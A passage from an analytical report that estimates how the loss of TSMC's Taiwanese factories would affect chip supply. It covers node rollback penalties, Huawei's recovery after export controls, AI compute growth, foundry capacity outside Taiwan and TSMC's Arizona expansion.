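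The physical stages are also hard for AI to speed up. In a 2026 discussion published as Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Growing Impact On Chip Design And EDA Tools*, Thomas Andersen of Synopsys said that the long run times of design tools are an unsolved problem for AI methods that learn by trying many designs. Borivoje Nikolic, a professor at Berkeley, added that these tools had been slow to use graphics processors. An AI can propose a new layout quickly, but engineers still need slow, detailed checks of its timing and power before they can trust it. Wang notes that proving two circuits do the same thing does not verify the timing or power of either, so those checks have to start again on the new process.

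AI may help most by increasing the number of designs engineers can port. TSMC reports that it made 11,895 products for 528 customers in 2023. After a sudden loss of access, thousands of designs would need new layouts at once, and the engineers who could do the work are already scarce. A third of the American semiconductor workforce is over 55, and Wong and colleagues say chip complexity is growing by about 50 percent a year while design productivity improves by about 20 percent. A tool that does overnight what used to take eight people ten months would let the same engineers move many more chips, even if each chip still spent as long in the factory.

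## What older processes can still do, and what Huawei's case shows

Moving a design to an older process makes the chip larger, slower and less power-efficient. A chip that TSMC makes at 5 nm would need about four and a half times the area at 12 nm, draw more than twice the power and run at about half the speed. Engineers can recover much of that loss by designing a new chip for the older process. Chips already in data centres would keep their full speed. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, has had to work with older processes since 2020, when American export rules cut it off from TSMC.

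### The same design on an older process

*Defying Moore*, an article in the computer science magazine *Communications of the ACM*, compares five process nodes. Its figures are all relative to 12 nm, so an area of 0.22 at 5 nm means a circuit takes up 22 percent of the space it would need at 12 nm. Delay is the time a signal takes to cross a circuit, and halving it lets the chip run twice as fast.

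| Process | Wafer price | Cost per transistor | Area | Power | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The circuits of a 100-square-millimetre chip made at 5 nm would cover about 455 square millimetres at 12 nm. A wafer has room for roughly 707 of the smaller chips or 155 of the larger ones. With one defect per ten square centimetres, 90 percent of the smaller chips and 63 percent of the larger ones would work. The older process would therefore need about 6.5 times as many wafers for the same number of working chips. A 12 nm wafer costs a little under half as much as a 5 nm one, so each working chip would cost about three times as much to make. Mature processes usually have fewer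 defects than new ones, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

The chip would also cost more to run. If the power figures describe each chip at its own full speed, the 12 nm version draws 2.3 times the power for twice as long, so it uses about 4.6 times the energy for the same job.

Nvidia could not move its largest processors this way. The H100 covers about 840 square millimetres, and at 12 nm it would need about 3,800, more than four times what a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia would have to leave out most of the circuits or split the design across five dies.

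The penalties are much smaller for a shorter step back. A design moved from 3 to 7 nm needs 2.9 times the area and 1.4 times the power, runs at about 60 percent of the speed, and costs 24 percent more per transistor. Moving from 3 to 5 nm raises the cost per transistor by only 4 percent. These figures support the sceptics, who expect most production to fall back by one or two generations.

The figures for the newest nodes are the least reliable. *Defying Moore* takes its numbers from a 2017 set of scaling equations that ends at 7 nm and a 2019 article on the cost of Apple's chips, both published before TSMC started 5 nm production. The columns are also inconsistent in places. At 3 nm, multiplying area by wafer price gives a relative cost of 0.37, but the table has 0.50. Still, the areas are close to later estimates. They imply density gains of 1.8-fold from 7 to 5 nm and 1.6-fold from 5 to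 3 nm, while Sankaralingam's *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) gives about 1.7-fold and less than 1.5-fold. If anything, the table slightly exaggerates the loss from a rollback.

### What a new design can recover

A processor's speed depends on more than its transistors. AI processors spend part of their time waiting for data from memory, and a newer process does little to shorten the wait, because the same high-bandwidth memory can sit beside a 16 nm chip or a 3 nm one. *Defying Moore* uses this to estimate how much an AI chip gains from a better process alone. The model divides a program's running time into three shares: *m*, when memory bandwidth sets the pace; *c*, when calculation does; and *d*, when short delays do. For a move from 12 to 3 nm, it gives

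speed-up = 1 ÷ (*m* + *c* ÷ 14.5 + *d* ÷ 2.6)

The 14.5 comes from fitting 6.7 times as many circuits into the same area and running them about 2.2 times as fast. The 2.6 is the square root of 6.7, on the assumption that extra area helps less when delays are the problem. For a large language model, the article sets *c* at 0.64 and *d* at 0.10, which leaves 0.26 for *m*. The speed-up is then 2.9, compared with 14.5 for pure calculation. The same calculation gives speed-ups of 2.6 for a move from 12 to 5 nm and 1.45 for a move from 7 to 3 nm.

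*Defying Moore* presents 2.9 as the limit for typical AI work, but the result depends heavily on the shares of time spent on calculation and other tasks. On Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm processor of the Volta generation, which alephnerd considered good enough for advanced weapons, the article measured calculation at 72 percent of the time for BERT, an early language model, and 80 percent for a speech recognition program. With those measured shares, the formula gives speed-ups of 3.2 and 4.5. The article tested the model only on the step from the V100 to Nvidia's 7 nm A100, where it overestimated the real speed-up for five of six programs, in most cases by less than a fifth. Nobody has tested it on the step to 3 nm.

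The article also examines how far a better design could make up for an older process. It describes Galileo, a processor made of many small identical tiles, each with its own memory, which pass data directly to one another. Galileo leaves out circuits that Nvidia's processors include for other work, such as very precise arithmetic. In simulations, a 12 nm Galileo of 498 square millimetres ran AI programs 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast as the much larger A100 and drew less power. A bigger version, also at 12 nm, was 1.4 times as fast as the H100 at running trained models and 1.1 times as fast at training them.

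The comparison with the H100 is weaker than those averages suggest. Galileo was slower than the H100 at training BERT, which of the six test programs most resembles today's large language models. *Defying Moore* attributes this to the H100's use of 8-bit numbers, which Galileo could also adopt. Galileo has only 32 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, so a large model would have to be split across more chips. Nobody has built the chip, and a new kind of processor needs new software, which the article calls a significant hurdle.

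Redesigning a chip also takes time. *Defying Moore* puts the usual path from code to a working chip at about 18 months, and a company would have to start it after losing TSMC unless it had already prepared a 12 nm design. Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, expects AI to shorten the early part of this work by generating and testing thousands of possible designs a week. Such tools could help companies redesign chips for older processes, but they would equally improve designs for new ones. Specialisation can bring a 12 nm chip up to the level of the H100, but the same specialised chip built at 5 nm would still have a 2.6-fold advantage.

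These results look very different from an earlier estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *AI Chips* (2020), which made the case for export controls on China, argued that using older AI chips raised costs and running times at least tenfold, mostly through energy use, and made it virtually impossible to develop leading AI systems. But it compared old chips with new ones, which differ in design as well as in transistors. The same is true of Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with the H100, which does 17 times as much computation per dollar. *Defying Moore* compares new designs on old processes. If the world lost TSMC, companies would at first have to rely on old designs and quick ports, so CSET's comparison would be the better guide to the first year or two, and *Defying Moore* to the years after that.

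### Chips already installed

Alephnerd's return to "2018–22 level technology" describes the chips that factories would make after the loss of TSMC. The world's total computing power would stay roughly at its level on the day of the cut-off. For AI, that would be a serious loss only because the total normally grows so fast.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total computing power of all AI chips sold so far was 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November 2026. The two rates are close, as expected when growth is steady.

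If the world's stock of computing power normally grows *g*-fold a year and deliveries stop for *t* years, the stock ends up at 1 ÷ *g*^*t* of what it would otherwise have been. If growth is 2.5-fold, a two-year halt leaves 1 ÷ 6.25, or 16 percent.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Nvidia chips since 2019 (Epoch AI) | 2.3-fold | 43% | 19% | 8% |
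| AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| All AI chips, latest year (Epoch AI) | 2.6-fold | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| All AI chips since 2022 (Stanford HAI) | 3.3-fold | 30% | 9% | 3% |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year (Epoch AI) | 4.6-fold | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The Epoch AI figure for Nvidia is an older estimate. The rate of 3.3 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which covers the surge of 2023. The 4.6-fold rise in agent capacity covers only one year. It is much larger because new chips have improved faster at running AI agents than at plain arithmetic.

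A complete halt is a worst-case assumption, because Samsung and Intel would go on making chips. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, chips made in the past year account for 60 percent of it. If other factories could supply a fifth of last year's output in each of the next two years, the stock would reach 20 percent of the expected level, compared with 16 percent under a complete halt. If they could replace last year's output in full, it would reach only 35 percent, because the forecast assumes that output keeps growing.

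Computing power grows through more chips as well as better ones. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the leading AI supercomputers became 2.5 times as powerful each year between 2019 and 2025, using 1.6 times as many chips, each 1.6 times as fast. If chips stopped improving for two years but factories could keep increasing their number at that pace, the leading machines would have 39 percent of their expected power. On these figures, missing chips and slower chips would each account for about half of the loss in a two-year halt, and a short lag in technology would reduce only the loss from slower chips.

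A sceptic can fairly object that these losses are measured against a forecast of growth that might not happen anyway. Growth has already slowed since 2023, and a shortage of electricity or money could slow it further without any war. Better software would also get more out of the frozen stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) cites measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which changing the program that runs the model raised output per chip almost fivefold on one Nvidia system.

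The existing chips would also stay useful longer than they do now. Epoch AI found that the median AI chip from Nvidia's V100 onward was still training leading models 3.9 years after its release. Companies retire chips from that work because better ones become available, which would not happen after a cut-off. But some chips fail every year, and owners could not easily replace them. New companies would find it hard to enter the market, because five American cloud and internet companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

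### Huawei's phones after 2020

Huawei's case is the closest thing to a real test of these estimates. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department barred chip factories anywhere in the world from using American equipment to make Huawei's designs without a licence. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and made its last deliveries in mid-September. Huawei used the months in between to stockpile chips. Its last phone processor from TSMC, the 5 nm Kirin 9000, went on sale in the Mate 40 phones that October.

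The stockpile did not last. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and about 35 million in 2021. Its total revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. Losing TSMC was only one cause. Huawei had also lost Google's apps in 2019, which hurt its sales outside China, and it sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, so Honor's phones no longer counted towards its total. Huawei kept selling some of its own phones with processors from the American company Qualcomm, but the export rules allowed only versions without 5G.

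Huawei returned in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7 nm process, a rollback of one generation from Huawei's 5 nm chip of 2020. That step took almost three years. In Ning and colleagues' model, laying out and making a phone chip at 7 nm takes about seven or eight months, so Huawei probably spent most of the time waiting for a Chinese factory that could do the work.

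Huawei's sales have only partly recovered. In October 2026 the company announced that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023 (Yicai Global, *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*, 2026). That is a little over 30 million a year, and the count may include tablets and other devices as well as phones.

The company has also raised density without a newer process. Its 2026 Kirin chip uses a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding, which stacks part of the processor's logic in two layers connected by very short vertical wires. Huawei reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint, 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher top speed. Each layer still needs wafer area, so stacking does little for a company short of factory space. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in its AI chips until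 2030, because large dies have low yields and produce far more heat than a phone processor.

### Huawei's AI chips

Before the cut-off, Huawei was close to Nvidia in AI hardware. According to TechInsights, its 2019 Ascend 910, also made by TSMC, came within 20 percent of the peak performance of Nvidia's A100 and used slightly less power. The gap has since widened with almost every generation.

| Period | Huawei's chip | Nvidia's chip | Nvidia's advantage in peak speed |
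|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Ascend 910 | A100 | Less than 1.3-fold |
| 2025 | Ascend 910C | B200 | 3.2-fold (16-bit) |
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | B300 | 6.75-fold (4-bit), about 4.5-fold (8-bit) |
| 2027, projected | Ascend | Rubin | 17.5-fold (4-bit) |

The number of bits determines how precisely the chip stores each number. Nvidia's newest chips gain the most from 4-bit numbers, which many AI companies do not yet use for training, so the 4-bit figures overstate Nvidia's advantage. At 8 bits, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100 of 2022. Epoch AI therefore puts Huawei about four years behind and expects it to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Nvidia's speed advantage grows even while the lag in years stays the same, because its chips are improving quickly.

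Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. In H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same peak speed, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Much of that output has depended on foreign parts. In 2024 Huawei got about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo, despite the export rules. A teardown of the 910C showed processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of this memory in the last months of 2024, before the United States restricted its sale. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026.

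Memory now limits Huawei's output more than processor dies do. About 430,000 of this year's chips use stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory, 80,000 more use newly smuggled memory, and about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The remaining 750,000 are a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory. Huawei designed this version for reading a user's request, the part of running a model that depends least on moving data quickly. Epoch AI bases the smuggling figures partly on jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls them highly speculative. It expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese memory.

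SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* was more optimistic about the processor dies. It estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that 20,000 a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. The two estimates are compatible because the dies are of limited use without memory to go with them.

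The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a more drastic estimate, that Huawei would make less than half as much as Nvidia even if it increased its output a hundredfold by 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's 2026 output. The hundredfold claim is plausible only if it counts just the Huawei chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia outproduces nearly 200-fold.

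Huawei's own accounts are more optimistic. In August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). That may well be true, but export controls and Chinese purchasing rules both keep Nvidia's chips out, so it is weak evidence of which chip buyers would choose. In September Huawei also brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters and admitted that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

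### Yields, clusters and power

SMIC does not publish its yields, but Huawei's designs give some indication of them. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them made by TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the dies to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to raise the yield. As an illustration, it supposes that 70 percent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. The formula for random defects then implies that 35 percent of the 950's dies would be free of defects, compared with 18 percent of dies as large as the 910C's. The disadvantage of smaller dies is that each chip has less room for circuits.

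Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips. It outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but uses about four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast, based on the two chips' peak speeds, so it uses about 2.4 times the power for the same computing. From the table of process nodes, we would expect about a twofold difference between chips at 7 and 5 nm, which are roughly the processes involved. A company with plentiful electricity can therefore make up for an older process if it can get enough chips.

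Larger systems are harder to judge. Huawei plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips by the end of 2026, but distant chips in the system share connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system down.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 81,000 H100-equivalents by August 2026 and used 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The existing buildings at Horinger, which contain 910B and 910C chips, use about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A building planned for 2028 with Ascend 950 chips would use about 3.6 kilowatts. Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on satellite images of cooling equipment, so some of the difference may be measurement error.

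Software adds to the loss, because Huawei's programming tools are much less mature than Nvidia's and developers find its chips hard to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. The Chinese delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

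### How far Huawei's experience applies to others

Sceptics can point out that Huawei lost access to TSMC, the best foundry in the world, and survived. Within three years it had a competitive phone again, with a chip one generation behind the last one TSMC made for it. It makes hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and its estimated lag of three to four years is close to the setback the lag-and-rollback argument predicts. Huawei managed this with SMIC, a much weaker foundry than Samsung or Intel.

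People who think the danger is real can cite the same record. Six years after the cut-off, Huawei's phone business is far smaller than it was in 2019, and its AI chips, once nearly as fast as Nvidia's, now have a small fraction of their speed. Huawei's recovery also relied on TSMC wafers and Korean memory that it was not supposed to have. The harm to Huawei was much greater than a four-year lag suggests, because it made too few chips as well as slower ones.

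Neither reading applies directly to a world where everyone loses TSMC. Huawei was competing with companies that still had TSMC's chips, so customers who could not get a good Huawei phone bought an Apple or a Xiaomi. If all these companies lost TSMC together, none would lose customers to a rival with newer chips, though they would all have fewer phones to sell.

Other companies would also have choices the export rules denied Huawei. They could take their designs to Samsung or Intel, and Nvidia could still buy high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and the United States, as long as the war did not spread to Korea. Huawei's case is therefore too pessimistic a guide on technology.

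Huawei, however, was better placed in packaging than Nvidia would be. China has large packaging companies with decades of experience, so Huawei could have its chips assembled at home. Nvidia would lose its Taiwanese packaging along with the processor dies.

Huawei also had an easier time finding supply than TSMC's customers would after a general cut-off. It was one customer looking for a new factory, in a country whose government badly wanted it to find one, whereas all of TSMC's customers would need the same few factories at once. Huawei could also fill its gaps because other suppliers were still working normally. It got phone processors from Qualcomm, memory from Samsung and wafers that TSMC unknowingly made for it. If TSMC stopped production, nobody could buy such substitutes from it. Huawei had four months' notice in 2020 to build up a stockpile, and a blockade or an invasion might give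 TSMC's customers much less.

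## How much production exists outside Taiwan

Chipmakers outside Taiwan have roughly half of the world's capacity at 7 nm and below. Intel and Samsung built most of it, largely for their own products. The orders that TSMC's Taiwanese factories now fill would need several times the capacity that is likely to be free. Older chips would be easier to replace, as long as Chinese factories kept selling to everyone.

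### Capacity by node and country

Chipmakers rarely publish their capacity for each node, so most figures come from analysts and unnamed suppliers. For TSMC's newest nodes, the estimates roughly agree. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put 3 nm capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, and TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) expected 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. For 2 nm, TrendForce reported growth from 30,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 100,000 at the end of 2026. TSMC is starting 2 nm production only in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Intel's 18A line in Arizona probably tops out at about 40,000 wafers a month, according to a blog post, Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one*.

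TSMC's revenue gives a rough idea of its capacity at 5 and 7 nm. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned 33 percent of its wafer revenue from 3 nm, 28 percent from 5 nm (which includes 4 nm) and 10 percent from 7 nm. Based on the prices in *Defying Moore*, a 3 nm wafer costs 1.24 times as much as a 5 nm wafer and 1.55 times as much as a 7 nm wafer. If TSMC processed 175,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, it processed about 180,000 at 5 nm and 80,000 at 7 nm.

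Some of the 5 nm wafers come from Arizona. TSMC builds its factories in phases of about 25,000 wafers a month, according to Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026). If its 4 nm plant in Arizona is that size, Taiwan makes about 150,000 of the 5 nm wafers a month.

| Node class | Taiwan, wafers a month or share | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | Nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026 | Intel in Arizona, up to about 40,000; Samsung, not published |
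| 3 nm | About 180,000 | Samsung, not published; TSMC in Arizona from 2027 |
| 5–4 nm | About 150,000 (estimate) | TSMC in Arizona, about 25,000 (estimate); Samsung and Intel, not published |
| 7 nm | About 80,000 (estimate) | Samsung and Intel, not published; SMIC, about 60,000 at 7 nm and below |
| 10–22 nm | 40% of world capacity in 2022 | 60%, including the United States, South Korea and China |
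| 28 nm and above | 30% of world capacity | Mainland China 33%, all others 37% |

The first four rows give Taiwan about 510,000 wafers a month. SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment makers, expected world capacity at 7 nm and below to pass 1 million wafers a month in 2026 and reach 1.4 million in 2028, according to SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025). That leaves about half a million outside Taiwan in 2026. This rough estimate gives some support to alephnerd's claim that Samsung and Intel have caught up in 5 and 7 nm capacity, at least if their capacity is combined.

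Taiwan's lead is larger among factories that take outside orders. At 16 nm and below, Taiwan had 68 percent, the United States 12 percent, South Korea 11 percent and China 8 percent, according to TrendForce's 2023 figures, reported by Semiconductor Digest. TrendForce expects the gap to narrow slowly. In March 2025 it forecast that Taiwan would have 58 percent of advanced capacity in 2030 and the United States 22 percent, according to SemiMedia's *US advanced semiconductor capacity share projected to exceed 22% by 2030* (2025). A later TrendForce forecast, also reported by SemiMedia, lowered Taiwan's share to about 55 percent.

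### The shortage of 2026

TSMC could not meet demand for advanced chips in 2026 even with all its factories running, because it had cut spending on factories and equipment in 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT set off a surge of investment in AI. Spending rose to $41 billion in 2025. When TSMC announced an initial plan of $52–56 billion for 2026, its chief executive, Wei, told investors he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, because a mistake on that scale would be a disaster for the company, Stratechery reports. By July TSMC had added $8 billion to the plan, partly because its machines had become more expensive.

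Wei hoped only that the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029, because a new factory takes two to three years to build. In July, when asked whether demand for 3 nm and newer chips was 30 to 50 percent above supply, he declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap" (TSMC). In November 2025 he had said capacity was about three times short, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced node capacity falls short of AI demand* (2025).

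*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gives the most detailed account of the shortage. It found that chips had replaced electricity as the tightest limit on building AI data centres. TSMC's 3 nm lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025, but from late 2025 they ran at or above 100 percent, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. Customers had booked the company's 2 nm capacity through 2028, and they had booked all of its planned fourth Arizona factory before construction began. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

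Building a factory takes two to four years, and sometimes longer, according to CNAS. TSMC's first Arizona plant took more than four years, from the announcement in 2020 to commercial production in late 2024. Converting an existing line is faster. At a plant in Taichung, TSMC aimed to add 25,000 wafers a month of 3 nm capacity within a year by reusing the building and its workers, according to Global Semi Research.

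Companies that had lost TSMC could therefore expect little help from new factories for two years or more. The equipment for those factories is already in short supply and would be hard to get quickly. Customers that TSMC turns away are already looking for capacity at Samsung and Intel. This leaves less capacity for a rollback, but engineers would not have to port the chips that had already moved there in an emergency.

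### Replacing 5 nm production at 7 nm

If the world lost Taiwan's 150,000 wafers a month at 5 nm and tried to make the same chips at 7 nm, it would need about 300,000 wafers a month. Based on the areas in *Defying Moore*, each circuit would take up 1.8 times as much space, which would raise the requirement to about 273,000. Larger chips are also more likely to contain a defect. A chip of 100 square millimetres at 5 nm would cover 182 at 7 nm, and with one defect per ten square centimetres, the share of working chips would fall from 90 to 83 percent, which accounts for the rest of the increase.

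Making the same chips at 12 nm would take about 980,000 wafers a month, almost as much as the world's capacity at 7 nm and below. That would fill about 30 factories of the OECD's average size.

Nobody publishes how much of the foreign capacity is idle. The research firm Yole expects the world's foundries to run at around 70 percent of capacity through 2030, according to CRN Asia's *China could overtake Taiwan as world's biggest chip manufacturer by 2030*. If that rate applied to the advanced capacity outside Taiwan, 150,000 of its half a million wafers a month would be idle. The true figure is probably lower, because older lines tend to have more idle capacity than new ones. The table shows how the queue would grow if customers kept ordering at their old rate and the idle lines were all at 7 nm.

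| Spare capacity, wafers a month | Share of lost chips replaced | Backlog after one year, wafers | Wait for an order placed then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (30% idle) | 50% | 1.8 million | 1 year |
| 100,000 (20% idle) | 33% | 2.4 million | 2 years |
| 50,000 (10% idle) | 17% | 3.0 million | 5 years |

Many customers would cancel before waiting five years, so the queue is better read as a measure of how many products companies would have to give up. The table also leaves out the time needed to port the designs, during which available production lines would not help.

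The sceptics could object that some foreign lines are newer than 7 nm. If half of the 150,000 spare wafers were on lines as dense as TSMC's 5 nm, all 150,000 together would replace about three quarters of the lost chips instead of half.

But Taiwan would lose its other nodes at the same time. By area alone, replacing its 3 nm output would take about 510,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, and its 2 nm output about 330,000. With the 5 nm chips and Taiwan's own 7 nm production, the total is nearly 1.2 million, eight times the generous estimate of spare capacity.

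A rollback might not require the same circuits, however. Companies that accepted 2018 technology could make chips of the same size with fewer transistors, so they would need about as many wafers as before. The 150,000 spare wafers would have to replace Taiwan's 510,000, leaving the world with less than a third as many of these chips, each less capable than the one it replaced. The figures for advanced chips therefore support Breckenfeld and Khan on quantity, even with assumptions that favour the sceptics.

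### Who would get the chips first

Samsung and Intel would probably serve themselves first. Both make processors for their own products, and South Korean factories mostly supply South Korean demand, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Semiconductor Foundry Landscape to Transform by 2030*. Outside customers with contracts would come next. CNAS notes that long-term contracts already reserve much of the capacity for advanced chips and memory, so some buyers cannot get more at any price.

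Buyers would then compete for the remaining capacity, and AI companies could probably pay the most. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected Apple to outbid Nvidia, but the balance has since shifted toward AI companies. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 68 percent of its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, and 21 percent from smartphones, according to Zhang. SemiAnalysis expects AI chips to take 86 percent of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*.

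Chipmakers do not always sell to the highest bidder, though. TSMC has reserved capacity for Apple at lower prices than AI companies would pay, because Apple has been a reliable customer for years. Samsung and Intel might favour their own long-standing customers for the same reason.

Carmakers would be in a weak position. Early in the pandemic they cancelled chip orders, and foundries gave the capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered, the carmakers could not get it back, which cost the industry an estimated $210 billion in revenue in 2021. They accounted for only 4 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so they have little power to bid against Nvidia. Governments would probably intervene to protect military and medical buyers, starting with the factories on their own territory.

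Companies could not solve the problem by buying similar logic chips from another supplier, as they often can with memory. Dan Kim, former chief economist of the American office that awarded $39 billion in chip factory subsidies, explained the difference in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*. Memory makers follow common standards, so a server maker can replace one company's chips with another's. When Kim worked at SK Hynix, its chief executive limited the company's share of sales to customers such as Dell so that they would have other suppliers. Logic chips have no such standard. Kim thinks the most sensible way for Nvidia or AMD to have two sources is to make different models in different places.

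### Spare capacity for older chips

The sceptics' case is stronger for older chips. Wei said in July that demand for mature nodes was weak outside a few areas, mainly image sensors and the chips that manage power in data centres. Factories that make ordinary microcontrollers therefore have spare capacity.

The share of Taiwan's production that factories elsewhere could absorb depends on how analysts count capacity. Yole gives Taiwan 23 percent of foundry capacity and mainland China 21 percent, according to Notebookcheck's *China's foundry capacity set to hit 30 percent by 2030*. If foundries ran at 70 percent of capacity before the loss, the factories outside Taiwan would have 77 units of capacity for 70 units of demand, which is just enough. With TrendForce's 2023 shares, 46 percent for Taiwan and 26 percent for China, they would have only 54 units for the same demand. Yole's share for Taiwan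 is probably smaller because Yole also counts factories that chip companies run for themselves.

| Whose figures | Demand covered without Taiwan | Demand covered without Taiwan and China |
|---|---|---|
| Yole, all foundry capacity | All | 80% |
| TrendForce, all foundry capacity | 77% | 40% |
| Tom's Hardware, 28 nm and older | All, with every line full | 53% |

These are upper limits because they assume that any factory can make any chip and can run at 100 percent for years without stopping for maintenance. Even so, the sceptics can reasonably claim that the world would keep most of its supply of older chips if Chinese factories continued to sell them.

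The right-hand column describes a war in which they did not. The United States and its allies would lose between a fifth and three fifths of their supply, and the shortage would probably be worse each year, because China's share of capacity at 28 nm and above is rising. TrendForce expects that share to grow from 33 percent in 2024 to 45 percent in 2027. Campanella and Haigh's worry about dependence on Chinese factories is therefore most serious when a rollback would rely on them.

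### TSMC's plants in Arizona and elsewhere

TSMC is expanding abroad faster than ever, but faster still in Taiwan. In October, Wei said that nearly 20 factories were under construction. Zhang reports that over the next few years TSMC will build 13 advanced and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

| Plant | Process | State in late 2026 | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | Running and profitable | Since late 2024 |
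| Arizona 2 | 3 nm | Built; TSMC is installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona 3 | 2 nm class | Under construction; equipment due in September 2027 | Probably mid-2028 or later |
| Arizona 4 | Not announced | Site preparation began by July | No date |
| Arizona 5 | Not announced | Ground-breaking planned for 4 December | No date |
| Japan 2 | 3 nm | Planned | 2028 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment dates for Arizona. The 2028 estimate for the third plant assumes it takes about as long to start up as the second. The date for the fifth plant comes from EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). TSMC's other foreign projects will not replace much advanced production. Its first plant in Japan makes image sensors and its German plant will make chips for cars and industry, both on mature nodes.

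If each Arizona plant handles 25,000 wafers a month, the first three will have a combined capacity of 75,000 when full, about 15 percent of Taiwan's current capacity at 7 nm and below. The $265 billion that TSMC has promised would pay for far more. The company had planned six factories under an earlier commitment of $165 billion, and in July Wei said the extra $100 billion would probably pay for four or more, including packaging plants. Ten plants handling 25,000 wafers a month each would have about half of Taiwan's current capacity. But Wei gave no firm schedule and said the pace would depend on the market. He is also looking at sites in Texas and discussing whether TSMC could run part of Musk's Terafab.

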